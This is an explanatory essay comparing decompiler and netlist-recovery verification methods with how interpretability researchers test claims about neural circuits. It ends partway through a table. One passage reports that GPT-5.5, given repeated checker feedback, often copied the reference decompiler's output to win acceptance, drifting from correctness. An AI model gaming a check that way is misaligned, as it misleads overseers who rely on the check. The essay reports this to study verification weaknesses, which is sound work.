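# What software and hardware reverse engineering standards imply for claims about neural mechanisms

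## What makes a reverse-engineered description correct?

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished product works by examining it, without its plans. In computing, the product is usually a compiled program or a chip, and the engineer produces a readable account of it, such as source code or a hardware design. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to do the same for neural networks. They look inside a trained network and report that it runs a certain algorithm, or that a few of its parts produce a certain behaviour.

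A compiled program, a chip's gates and a neural network's numbers are all *artifacts*, and a readable account of any of them is a *recovered description*. A *mechanism claim* is a statement about how a network computes something internally, not only about what it outputs. Software and hardware engineers have exact ways to check a recovered description against its artifact. "Correct" can mean several things, and whether those checks suit mechanism claims depends on which meaning is intended.

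### From source code, hardware designs and data to artifacts

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of numeric instructions that a processor executes. (Assembly is the same instructions written as text.) The processor doesn't need names or comments. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists what compilation removes or blurs, including the names of variables and functions, the comments, and much of the information about whether a value is a number, a character or an address. The compiler also turns loops and conditions into jumps between instructions. Optimisation obscures the original structure further, for instance by copying the body of one function into another.

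A decompiler is a tool that turns a binary back into source code. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a machine-checked proof and uses a short function to show what compilation loses. The function takes a number x and calls a second function to get y. If x is zero, it passes y to a third function and returns the result; otherwise it returns x + y. In the assembly, x appears only as the contents of register 19, one of the processor's small storage slots. The test "is x zero?" becomes "jump if register 19 is not zero". The call to the third function is a bare jump that a reader has to recognise as a call. Other instructions save and restore registers and match nothing in the source code.

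Hardware designers write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes registers, arithmetic and control in readable form. A synthesis tool converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. In an example from *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026), the designer's "counter + 1" becomes a chain of XOR and AND gates. According to *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2017), the netlist also lacks meaningful names, module boundaries and hierarchy.

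Someone who has only the chip must first extract the netlist from it. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how analysts dissolve the package, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope, stitch the images together and trace the wires. This process introduces errors, yet almost all the algorithms used to analyse the resulting netlist assume it has none.

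A neural network computes by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, with simple non-linear steps in between. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the fixed numbers it multiplies by, and its *activations* are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. A neuron is a unit whose activation is a single number. Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine blocks of neurons with *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one block of neurons, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for analyzing the internals of such models.

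Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's error on examples. The finished file holds the weights but not the examples or the history of adjustments. A more basic difference from compilation is that training had no readable account of the computation to discard. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and that the network learns its capabilities.

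### Olah's comparison of weights with a binary

The idea that one can reverse engineer a network as one would a program owes much to Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, an article that Olah co-wrote, had already likened weights to compiled assembly instructions and neurons to registers or variables. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, spelled the comparison out:

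| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

In the simplest definition Olah considers, a *feature* is a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in its activation space.

Olah used the comparison to argue that nobody can understand a network or a program by going through its inputs, since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. Programmers can understand a program anyway because its code is a compact description of what it does on all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, so in principle researchers could use them the same way. Olah also argued that a reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables, because an instruction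 like y = x + 5 means nothing until the reader knows what x and y are. Interpretability researchers likewise have to divide activations into pieces that make sense separately, which is hard because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Olah called the essay a very informal discussion of intuitions, and its table is an analogy. Somebody wrote source code for any ordinary binary, so at least one readable description of it exists, and a reverse engineer can ask what a sensible programmer would have written. A trained network has no such source code. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. That network turned out to have a compact description. The analogy does not show whether a given behaviour of a large model has one, so that remains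 a hypothesis.

Network researchers have one advantage over people who take chips apart, because they can work from the exact weights instead of blurred photographs.

A neural network's lack of source code also matters less to correctness than one might expect, because software engineers cannot use the original source as their standard either. Shimane and colleagues point out that decompilation does not in general recover the unique original program, and Priya and colleagues describe any decompiled program as one representative of a class of equivalent programs. Similarly, in hardware, *RTLREX* (2026), on recovering RTL from gates, notes that an algebraic expression, a sum of products and a case statement can all express one function. A standard of correctness therefore has to relate the description to the artifact rather than to the original source.

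### Behaviour, organisation and simplicity

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of anything, from an engine to a neural network, into three steps: breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. A test can check whether the description behaves like the artifact, whether its internal organisation corresponds to the artifact's, or whether it is simpler than the artifact.

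A description can pass on some of these and fail on others. Efe and colleagues, whose system uses language models to rewrite netlists as RTL, ran into one such case. Their formal proof compares the behaviour of the recovered RTL with that of the netlist, and a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist passes it perfectly while explaining nothing. They therefore added a measure of compression,

$$R = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{bool}}(\text{answer})}{N_{\text{bool}}(\text{netlist})}$$

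where $N_{\text{bool}}$ counts the bitwise Boolean operators (AND, OR, XOR, NOT) in each text. A copy scores 0, and they accept a recovery only if it passes the proof and removes more than 60% of the operators. The measure is a stand-in for readability, and an imperfect one. A long table of cases contains few Boolean operators and can score well, as they acknowledge, so they also count all operators and limit the size of tables.

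A description can reproduce a program's behaviour and still be wrong about its organisation. Suppose a binary sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, and a decompiler returns short, clear source code that splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. The outputs agree on every list, but the source code is a false account of how the binary sorts. A programmer who only wants to recompile the program loses nothing and will probably get a faster program for long lists, but a researcher who made the corresponding claim about a neural network would be wrong. The main difficulty in applying engineering standards to networks is that claims about mechanisms concern organisation, while the strongest engineering checks mostly test behaviour.

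Some checks also compare part of a program's internal state. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter notion of equivalence than equal output, requiring every variable on a watch list in one program to have a variable with an equal final value in the other. The two sorting programs could still pass, since both finish with the same sorted list in memory.

### The parts of an equivalence claim

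"Behaves like the artifact" needs a definition. *Semantic equivalence* means giving the same observable results on every input in a stated domain, so a claim of equivalence has three parts: a domain of inputs $D$, a list of observable results $O$, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for how far two results may differ and still count as the same. An artifact $A$ and a description $B$ are equivalent when

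$$\forall x \in D,\ \forall o \in O:\quad \lvert o(A,x) - o(B,x) \rvert \le \varepsilon$$

where $o(A,x)$ is the value of observable $o$ when $A$ runs on input $x$. An input that breaks the condition is a *counterexample*.

A compiled function might halve a whole number by shifting its binary digits one place to the right, and also add one to a counter in memory each time it runs. A decompiler might translate this function as "return x / 2". The shift rounds down, while division in C rounds towards zero, so the two results differ by one for negative odd numbers and agree otherwise. For −3, the binary returns −2 and the decompiled source returns −1.

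| Domain | Observables | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and above | Return value | 0 | Equivalent |
| All whole numbers | Return value | 0 | Not equivalent; −3 is a counterexample |
| All whole numbers | Return value | 1 | Equivalent |
| Zero and above | Return value and counter | 0 | Not equivalent; every input is a counterexample |

All four verdicts are right. What would be wrong is to announce that the source is "equivalent" and leave the other columns blank.

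Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, build a similar specification for comparing programs, adding assumptions about the environment (files, clocks, outside services) and a rule for runs that never finish. They also require the specification to be fixed independently of the comparison. Otherwise, someone whose claim failed on −3 in the table could exclude negative numbers afterwards and keep the claim.

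The definition also applies to neural networks. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) applies it to a simple class of them, with a procedure for finding the inputs on which two networks differ by more than a chosen tolerance. For a language model, the choice of domain and observable is less obvious. The domain might be all possible texts or only sentences of one pattern. The observable might be the model's top answer or the probability it gives to every possible next word. The choice of observable matters because a tiny shift in probabilities can change the top answer when two candidates are close, while a large shift elsewhere can leave it unchanged.

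### Grades of evidence

With a claim of equivalence stated, the evidence for it comes in grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. Sampled tests: run the artifact and the description on some inputs and compare the results.
2. Searched-for counterexamples: hunt deliberately for an input on which they differ.
3. Bounded proof: show that no counterexample exists up to a stated limit, such as twenty clock cycles or one region of inputs.
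4. Full proof: show that no counterexample exists anywhere in the domain.
5. Byte-identical recompilation: compile the recovered source and get the original binary back, byte for byte.

Proofs can cover the inputs that tests miss, often with the help of a *solver*, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints or proves that none exist. But no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so full proofs come from restricted settings. For instance, Priya and colleagues handle only code compiled by CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof.

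Recompilation avoids reasoning about what programs mean, because it only compares two files. *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) searches for source code whose recompiled assembly matches the target, except for concrete addresses. A match also constrains organisation, because the same instructions must come out in the same order. Recompilation's place at the top of the list is debatable, though, because the method assumes the compiler is correct. Every check has a *trusted base*, the things it assumes are correct without checking them. In Priya and colleagues' decompiler, the trusted base includes the front end that reads the assembly text.

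Trained networks have no obvious counterpart to this grade. Training turns data into weights, so rerunning it would not show that a proposed algorithm leads to those weights.

### Neural circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Interpretability researchers usually describe a mechanism as a *neural circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to produce a behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea and defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. Later work often uses attention heads and blocks of neurons as the components. In a much-studied example, GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". The mechanism claim is that a particular set of attention heads finds that name.

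To test a neural circuit, researchers use *ablation*: they replace some of the network's internal signals and see what changes. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, describe three common replacements for the signals outside the neural circuit. Zero ablation puts in zeros, mean ablation puts in averages over many prompts, and resampling puts in the signals that the network produced on some other prompt. *Faithfulness* is how closely the output then matches that of the whole network. Their main score for a neural circuit $S$ under a replacement $a$ is

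$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $p_M$ is the whole network's probability distribution over answers to prompt $x$, and $p_{S,a}$ is the distribution when everything outside $S$ is ablated. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, so the best score is zero. The score is an average over prompts, so a bad failure on a rare prompt barely changes it.

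This is a sampled test by the grades above, because Geng and colleagues compute the score from 100 prompts per task. It also runs under unusual conditions, because the components left in place receive replaced inputs and may compute something they would not in the intact network.

A neural circuit starts with an advantage over decompiled code on organisation, since it consists of the network's own parts. But a list of parts is not an algorithm, and a high score alone is not enough to support the claim that those heads find the unrepeated name. Geng and colleagues treat reproducing the model's answers as one requirement for recovering a mechanism, and allow that different neural circuits may meet it.

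## How is decompiled code checked against the original program?

A decompiler has to infer the information that the compiler discarded, sometimes incorrectly. Checks for these errors differ in which inputs they cover and which assumptions they rely on.

### Where a decompiler has to guess

*D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing decompilers, divides decompilation into four stages: disassembly, lifting, recovery of higher-level structure, and code output.

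Disassembly turns the bytes of a binary into assembly instructions. The disassembler must work out where each function begins and where each jump leads. Some jumps go to addresses the program computes as it runs. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* that disassemblers resolve these jumps with heuristics and data-flow reasoning.

Lifting translates the instructions into an intermediate representation, a uniform language that makes every effect on registers and memory explicit. For example, an "add" instruction on an Intel processor changes a register and sets several one-bit flags, and the lifted code has to include both effects. Lifting involves less guesswork, but an error carries over into every later step.

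Much of the guessing happens in the third stage. In lifted code, a value is just 32 or 64 bits. The decompiler infers from how the program uses the value whether it is a signed number, an unsigned number, an address or part of a larger structure. It also rebuilds loops and conditions from jumps. Zou and colleagues counted 151 heuristic rules in Ghidra, a decompiler from the US National Security Agency, and 41 in angr, another open-source tool. A decompiler commonly applies such rules hundreds of times to a single instruction.

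The last stage prints the result as C, and it can also introduce mistakes. Ghidra used to print some one-byte constants wrongly, turning the test "code < 255" into "code < −1", which is false for every value that variable can hold.

Rules that look harmless separately can also produce an error together. In one case Zou and colleagues traced, a program read a character and tested whether it was less than 128. The lifted code used the opposite test, 128 ≤ x. A Ghidra rule rewrote this as 127 < x, which is equivalent for whole numbers. Another rule shortened the constant to eight bits, since 127 fits. A later step, meant to improve readability, reversed the condition to x < 128 but left the constant at eight bits, where the bit pattern for 128 represents −128. The decompiled code therefore tested whether the character was less than −128, which is never true. Switching off either rule removed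 the error.

A programmer who suspects a compiler's optimisations of causing an error can switch them all off and still get a correct program. Switching off all of a decompiler's rules may make its output badly wrong, because those rules supply information that the binary lacks.

### Readable output and accurate output

Zou and colleagues attribute much of decompilers' inaccuracy to a trade-off with readability, since developers add rules mainly to make the output look human-written. Of the 15 decompilers they surveyed, only three included methods for preserving the program's meaning. They also cite a study in which 11 of 16 reverse engineers paid less attention to decompiler output because they thought it error-prone.

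Liu and colleagues give an example where the more readable decompiled version is the wrong one. The original function takes five signed integers and returns the position of the first one that is not positive. The decompiler angr produces a tidy chain of conditions that is easier to follow than the original source code, but it declares the integers as unsigned, so it treats −1 as a huge positive number and skips it. Ghidra's version is harder to read. It has an extra variable, a condition that changes a value while testing it, and the odd expression (0 < e) + 4, which is 4 if the last number is not positive and 5 if it is. However, it gives the right answer for negative numbers too.

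### Recompiling the output and running it

The most direct check is to compile the decompiled source and run it on the same inputs as the original. Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2019) did this with eight Java decompilers in *The Strengths and Behavioral Quirks of Java Bytecode Decompilers*. Java compilers produce bytecode, instructions for a virtual machine, which still contain the names of classes and methods, so a Java decompiler has less information to recover than a C decompiler. The researchers took 14 projects with 2,041 classes, compiled most of them with two compilers, decompiled the results, recompiled the output and ran the projects' own tests.

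The tests exercised 2,397 of the compiled class files. The last column below divides the failures by all output that compiled and had tests.

| Decompiler | Compiled and passed | Compiled but failed | Failures among compiled output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procyon | 1,869 | 33 | 1.7% |
| CFR | 1,713 | 22 | 1.3% |
| Fernflower | 1,435 | 21 | 1.4% |
| JADX | 1,408 | 78 | 5.2% |
| JD-Core | 1,375 | 82 | 5.6% |
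| Jode | 1,161 | 142 | 10.9% |
| Dava | 762 | 36 | 4.5% |
| Krakatau | 724 | 97 | 11.8% |

Harrand and colleagues use the term *deceptive decompilation* for output that compiles but behaves differently from the original program. They consider it worse than output that fails to compile, because the reader has no warning of the error.

Tiny errors in decompiled code can make the recompiled program fail. In one project, a method with a parameter called server checked that a shared field, Bukkit.server, was empty before storing a server object in it. JADX shortened "Bukkit.server" to "server", which inside that method means the parameter. The recompiled method therefore checked the parameter instead of the field and raised an error whenever it received a server, causing 11 tests to fail. In another project, Procyon left out a type conversion that looked redundant. Without it, a method that should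 have called a different method of the same name called itself until the program ran out of stack memory.

The researchers tried several decompilers in order and kept the first output that compiled. This raised the share of class files that passed from 78%, for Procyon alone, to 91%, but it also raised the number of deceptive results from 33 to 45. Successful compilation is weak evidence of how code behaves, so it is a poor way to choose between decompiled outputs.

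Results for C look much worse. Liu and colleagues compiled 240 small test functions into 640 binaries, ran five decompilers on them, and had language models repair the output for up to 50 rounds until it compiled. With the best combination of decompiler and model, 1.2% of programs printed exactly what the original printed, and 22.3% matched it at least partly. The 1.2% doesn't estimate the share of functions a decompiler gets right, because each program contained about 30 of the functions on average, so one faulty function could prevent an exact match, and the repairs may also have introduced errors.

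A project's own tests cover only what its programmers thought to test. Zhibo Liu and Shuai Wang, in *How Far We Have Come* (2020), used generated programs instead. According to Zou and colleagues, Liu and Wang started with random C programs generated by the tool Csmith and mutated them in ways that leave the results unchanged on a fixed set of inputs, for instance by adding code to a branch that those inputs never reach. They then ran the original and the decompiled version on those inputs and compared a sum of global variables at the end. If the sums differ, the decompiler has made a mistake.

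This method can produce any number of test programs, and each mutation gives the decompiler a new structure to handle. But it starts from source code, so it cannot test the decompilation of a binary whose source is unavailable. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, add that the study mostly used unoptimised programs for Intel-type processors and left out structs, the C construct that groups several values under one name. Decompilers often get structs wrong. The method would also miss two errors that cancelled out in the sum. Like any test, it shows agreement only on the inputs tested, which can leave many errors undetected.

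### Asking a solver for a difference

Instead of choosing inputs, an engineer can ask a solver to find one that separates the two versions. D-Helix does this one function at a time. It first tries to make the decompiled function compile, using the compiler's error messages to repair it for up to ten rounds. It then executes both versions *symbolically*, which means that the input is an unknown $a$ instead of a particular number. Each path through the function gives an expression for the return value and a condition on $a$ under which the program takes that path. Put together, these make one formula for each version, and the solver looks for an input on which the formulas disagree:

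$$\exists a:\ f_{\text{lifted}}(a) \neq f_{\text{recompiled}}(a)$$

If the solver proves that there is no such $a$, the two formulas agree on every input.

Zou and colleagues illustrate this with two functions that each take a single byte. One returns 1 if the byte is 7 or 15, and 0 otherwise. The other clears the bit worth 8, then returns 1 if the result is 7, and 0 otherwise. Because 7 and 15 differ only in that bit, the functions return the same result for every input, even though their code looks different. Trying all 256 bytes would confirm this. Two 64-bit arguments have too many possible values to try them all, but a solver can still reason about the formulas.

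Researchers ran D-Helix on 2,004 binaries and object files, from which Ghidra and angr produced about 93,000 decompiled functions. D-Helix flagged 4,515 functions as wrongly decompiled and led the researchers to 25 distinct bugs, 17 of them previously unknown.

D-Helix managed to recompile and compare only about 52,500 of the 93,000 functions, so dividing the 4,515 errors by 93,000 gives a misleading error rate of about 5%. Among the functions it compared, 443 of Ghidra's 36,628 were wrong (1.2%), as were 4,071 of angr's 15,877 (26%). In a sample of 500 of angr's failures, 30% had no body. Most of the functions D-Helix didn't compare had failed to recompile, usually because the decompiler got a type or structure wrong, so the true error rate is probably higher than the measured one.

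D-Helix can also miss differences between the C code and the binary. Its formulas describe only return values, so a decompiled function that fails to update a counter in memory would pass. If symbolic execution takes too long, D-Helix cuts loops short. It also replaces every call to another function with the sum of the lowest bytes of the arguments, so a call to the wrong function with the right arguments would look the same.

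D-Helix compares the decompiled code with the lifted code, not with the binary. If the lifter misrepresents an instruction, the decompiler and the checker both rely on that misrepresentation, so the check doesn't detect the error. Zou and colleagues chose this design to test the stages after lifting, but someone who wants to know what the binary does also has to trust the lifter.

The D-Helix paper also describes an error that the checker missed because it relied on the decompiler it was checking. A function passed its argument to an external function, but the decompiler wrongly concluded that the external function took no arguments. D-Helix takes each function's argument count from the decompiler and uses it for both the original program and the decompiled code. Both formulas therefore omitted the argument, and the solver correctly reported that they were equal.

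Some newer checks compare more than final results. Abusabha and Hwang describe DiscScope, which symbolically executes the original and recompiled binaries side by side and compares their variables, stack positions and branches as they run. This is closer to what a claim about mechanism would need, because it can show that two programs reach the same answer by different steps.

### Getting the same bytes back

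Schulte, Ruchti and colleagues, in *Evolving Byte-Equivalent Decompilation from "Big Code"*, treat decompilation as a search. Their tool starts with a population of candidate programs built from a database of human-written code or from other decompilers' output. It compiles each candidate with the original compiler, scores it by how closely its bytes match the target, and then mutates and recombines the better ones. If a candidate matches perfectly, the recovered source reproduces everything the binary does, including its bugs and security holes.

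The search succeeded on 10 of 19 small C programs and typically matched about 81% of the instructions in the other nine. The tool could not handle structs. A partial match is still useful because the tool can show which lines of source correspond to the matched regions.

One of the successes was a program that adds up even Fibonacci numbers until the total reaches a million. The recovered source has different variable names and declares two variables as "long int" where the original has "int", yet it compiles to the same bytes. So even a perfect match doesn't show that the recovered source has the original names or the original type for every variable.

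A byte-for-byte check is also stricter than most users need. In the Java study, CFR's output passed the tests for 1,713 class files, but this check would have rejected 599 of them because they recompiled to different bytecode. Some of the differences were harmless, such as a reversed condition with its two branches swapped. The check also requires the right compiler, version and settings, which an engineer with an unknown binary may not have.

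### Proving the decompiler's steps

One can also try to prove in advance that the decompiler makes no mistakes. Verbeek, Olivier and Ravindran, in *Sound C Code Decompilation for a subset of x86-64 Binaries*, built a decompiler called FoxDec along these lines. For its main steps they wrote down what it would mean for the step to be correct. One step summarises a block of instructions $b$ as a set of assignments, $\text{symb}(b)$, and the condition is

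$$\forall \sigma:\quad \text{exec}(b,\sigma) = \text{eval}(\text{symb}(b),\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ is a state of the registers and memory. From any starting state, running the instructions and carrying out the assignments must lead to the same final state. In their example, one instruction doubles a variable and the next multiplies it by 3, and the summary multiplies it by 6.

They proved the rules for such simplifications with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and also proved the algorithm that turns jumps into loops and conditions. A solver then works out which memory accesses must touch the same variable.

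These guarantees have limits. FoxDec cannot handle jumps to computed addresses, because it could then miss some of the code. The user has to supply information about function signatures and the right header files. No procedure can always determine whether a value is a number or an address. For example, if the constant 4257968 falls within the program's data area, FoxDec treats it as a number, attaches a warning and leaves the decision to the user.

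The proofs do not cover everything either. The trusted base includes an outside disassembler and a set of instruction meanings that originally came from machine learning, which Verbeek and colleagues describe as highly reliable. It also includes their own code, because FoxDec runs a reimplementation of the control-flow algorithm they proved in Isabelle, and the proof would not reveal a mistake in the reimplementation.

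### Translation validation

A proof like FoxDec's depends on knowing what the decompiler does at each step, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model. Language models have still become good decompilers. They can invent sensible variable names and undo a compiler's rearrangements, but they also make mistakes that look plausible.

*Translation validation* checks each translation separately instead of proving the translator correct. Compiler engineers use it to confirm that an optimisation has not changed what a program does. Only the checker has to be right, so the translator can be a black box that relies on guesswork and changes from one version to the next. No checker can settle every case, so one that never accepts a wrong translation must reject some correct ones.

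Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026), in *Faultless*, apply the method to language models. Faultless compares a model's C code with the output of a conventional decompiler, which is less readable but goes wrong in more predictable ways. To accept the model's version, it has to show that both functions:

- return the same value,
- leave the same contents in the memory they can reach, and
- make matching calls to other functions, with the same arguments and under the same conditions.

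The model may rename functions and global variables as long as it does so consistently.

Faultless uses induction to check loops. It shows that the variables in the two versions are equal when the loops start, and that if they are equal at the start of one pass, they are still equal at the end. This covers any number of passes but requires each loop in one version to have a counterpart in the other. Faultless could not match a sort that swaps neighbours with one that splits and merges, even though both sort correctly, so it tests a little of a program's organisation as well as its behaviour.

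The comparison is lenient in other respects. It ignores the order of calls, so a function that prints "a" and then "b" counts as equivalent to one that prints "b" and then "a". It also usually treats integers as unlimited in size, so it misses errors that occur only when a number overflows. Dramko and colleagues made several such allowances because conventional decompilers often get types and arguments slightly wrong, and a strict comparison would reject nearly everything.

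One test measured how often Faultless could recognise a correct pair by giving it the original source code and the conventional decompilation of the same function. Faultless proved 51% of the pairs equivalent for unoptimised code and 43 to 45% for optimised code. Some of the remaining pairs crashed the tool and others were beyond what it could prove, so a rejection is only weak evidence of an error.

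An acceptance is much stronger evidence, though not conclusive. Another experiment compared a smaller model's predictions with the original source and used unit tests as a second check. Faultless accepted 531 predictions, of which 5 were wrong, or under 1%. But most of the predictions were right to begin with. Of the roughly 75 wrong ones on which Faultless reached a verdict, it accepted about one in fifteen. Most of these wrong acceptances came from a known flaw in how it handles loops that write to memory, which makes it accept a function that writes 0 into every item of a list as equivalent to one that writes 1.

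Faultless can also give a model feedback. Dramko and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to decompile a function that looks up an item in a table. The original calls a helper function that fetches the item and performs some extra checks. GPT-5.5 replaced the call with a simple array lookup, which reads naturally but is wrong because it omits the checks. Faultless reported the missing call, and GPT-5.5 put it back.

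### When the reference is wrong

Faultless shows only that a model's code agrees with a conventional decompiler's output. D-Helix found that decompilers are sometimes wrong, and when the conventional decompiler is wrong, code that agrees with its output doesn't match the binary. Dramko and colleagues examined 30 of the pairs that Faultless had failed to prove equivalent and found that the conventional decompiler had made a real mistake in 4 of them.

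If the reference is wrong and the model is right, Faultless will normally reject the correct answer. That wastes effort, but a person can investigate the rejection. It does more damage if the engineer passes the rejection back to the model as feedback, because the model may then replace its correct answer with the decompiler's error.

Faultless accepts an error if GPT-5.5's version and the decompiler's output both contain it. Shared errors would be unlikely if the model and the decompiler worked independently, but GPT-5.5 wrote its version from the decompiler's output, so it could reproduce a wrong constant or a missing argument.

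Repeated feedback makes the two versions even more alike. For unoptimised code, GPT-5.5 matched the reference in 73.5% of cases at first and in 92.1% after up to three more attempts. Its agreement with the original source, which it never saw, rose only from 55.9% to 58.2%. These figures understate how often the model was right, because Faultless fails to recognise many correct pairs. Dramko and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 often responded to a rejection by copying the reference. It turned readable expressions such as "root->left" back into arithmetic on memory addresses, and in extreme cases it reproduced almost the whole decompiled function.

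A check cannot detect an error in its own trusted base. It helps if that base is small, but it should also be independent of the work being checked. D-Helix missed the dropped argument because the checker and the decompiler relied on the same assumption about a function, and Faultless has the same weakness whenever the model copies from its reference. An engineer can reduce the risk by adding a check with a different trusted base, such as running the binary on a few inputs.

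### AI-written explanations of networks

Language models can also write explanations of neural networks. Translation validation suggests that nobody has to trust the model or know how it arrived at an explanation, as long as each explanation is checked independently. The explanation must be precise enough to check. "These heads find the unrepeated name" is too vague, but a program that predicts each head's output for a given sentence could be tested against the network.

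Interpretability researchers can check an explanation against the network itself, which is a better reference than Faultless has. They lose this advantage if they use a simpler surrogate model instead, because the check would miss any difference between the surrogate and the network. D-Helix has the same problem with differences between its lifted code and the original program.

A model that uses feedback to rewrite its explanation of a network until it passes could end up restating the network's weights, much as GPT-5.5 fell back on copying the decompiler's output. To prevent this, explanations of networks would need something like the compression requirement that Efe and colleagues set for hardware.

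A harder problem is that these checks barely test whether names are accurate. Faultless confirms that a model has renamed a function consistently, but not that "hash_table_find_index" accurately describes what the function does. A programmer can tolerate a misleading name because the code is still there to read. In an explanation of a network, labels such as "this head looks for repeated names" often make up most of the claim, and a check that only runs the description would leave them untested.

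## How much does passing tests establish?

A single counterexample refutes a claim of equivalence, no matter how many other inputs produce matching outputs. Passing every test doesn't prove that the outputs will match on any particular untested input. But if the testers drew their inputs at random, passing limits how common failures are likely to be among inputs drawn the same way.

### The bound for zero failures

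Suppose a description disagrees with its artifact on a fraction $p$ of the inputs that a sampling method produces. The chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is then $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, a clean result rules out any $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest failure rate left standing is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

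| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

Mechanical and electrical engineers have long certified equipment by requiring it to pass a set number of tests without a failure, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes. The rarer failures have to be, the more tests this takes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Showing with 99% confidence that the system meets this target takes about 46,000 independent demands without a failure.

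The bound covers only inputs drawn the same way as the tests. It also assumes that the tests are independent, and a thousand sentences made from one template may be equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Finally, it assumes that each test detects any failure that occurs. Medical researchers apply the same 3/n rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were.

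The easiest assumption to break is that the description was finished before testing began. If an engineer corrects the description after every failure and reruns the same tests, it will eventually pass them, but 3/n no longer applies, and the engineer needs to test the corrected description on fresh inputs. An engineer who decides when to stop by watching the results also needs a different calculation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of encountering a new kind of failure, which holds whenever testing stops.

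### Decompiled programs that pass their tests

In *Revisiting Re-executability*, Hu, Wang and Leach (2026) measured how often a program that passes its tests is still wrong. They used SymDec, a system in which a language model repairs Ghidra's output. They compiled 120 functions for two types of processor at four levels of optimisation, which gave 960 repair tasks with ten tests each. From each repair run, they took the first version that passed all ten tests and searched for counterexamples using symbolic comparison and fuzzing. Symbolic comparison uses a solver, as D-Helix does, while fuzzing runs the original and recompiled binaries on many randomly generated inputs. They counted a difference only if actually running both binaries on the same input gave different results.

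Symbolic comparison found differences in 4.5% of the versions and fuzzing in 2.4%. These figures are minimums, since neither search was exhaustive. They also measure something other than the 26% in the table above, which is a share of inputs for one program. The 4.5% is a share of programs, and a program belongs to it even if it goes wrong on only one input in a billion. (The 26% would not apply here in any case, because the language model had used the ten tests to make its repairs.)

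One of their examples is a function that checks whether a request, defined by a starting offset and a length, fits inside a buffer, a fixed block of memory. The original function rejects any request that runs past the end of the buffer. The decompiled version looks like the same check but accepts some of these requests. It adds the offset and the length and compares the sum with the buffer's capacity, but it does the addition in 32 bits, where adding 1 to the largest possible number, 4,294,967,295, gives 0. With a 100-byte buffer, an offset of 4,294,967,290 and a length of 6, the sum wraps around to 0. Because 0 is less than 100, the decompiled version accepts a request that starts more than four billion bytes past the end of the buffer.

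This version passed every supplied test, including tests at the edge of the buffer. Uniformly random inputs would also be unlikely to expose the difference, because with a capacity of 100, only about one pair of offset and length in 42.5 million triggers it. A solver can find such a pair by working backwards from the condition that the 32-bit sum is small while the true sum is large.

SymDec reports "no diff" when it has explored every path in its model of the two binaries, made all the comparisons and found no difference. It reports "partial no diff" when it ran out of time or memory but found no difference in the part it completed. The table gives the verdicts on the final versions, after the language model had also used the counterexamples from symbolic comparison. The functions came from two collections, DecompileBench and ExeBench.

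| Outcome, as a share of all tasks | DecompileBench | ExeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all ten tests | 98.8% | 95.6% |
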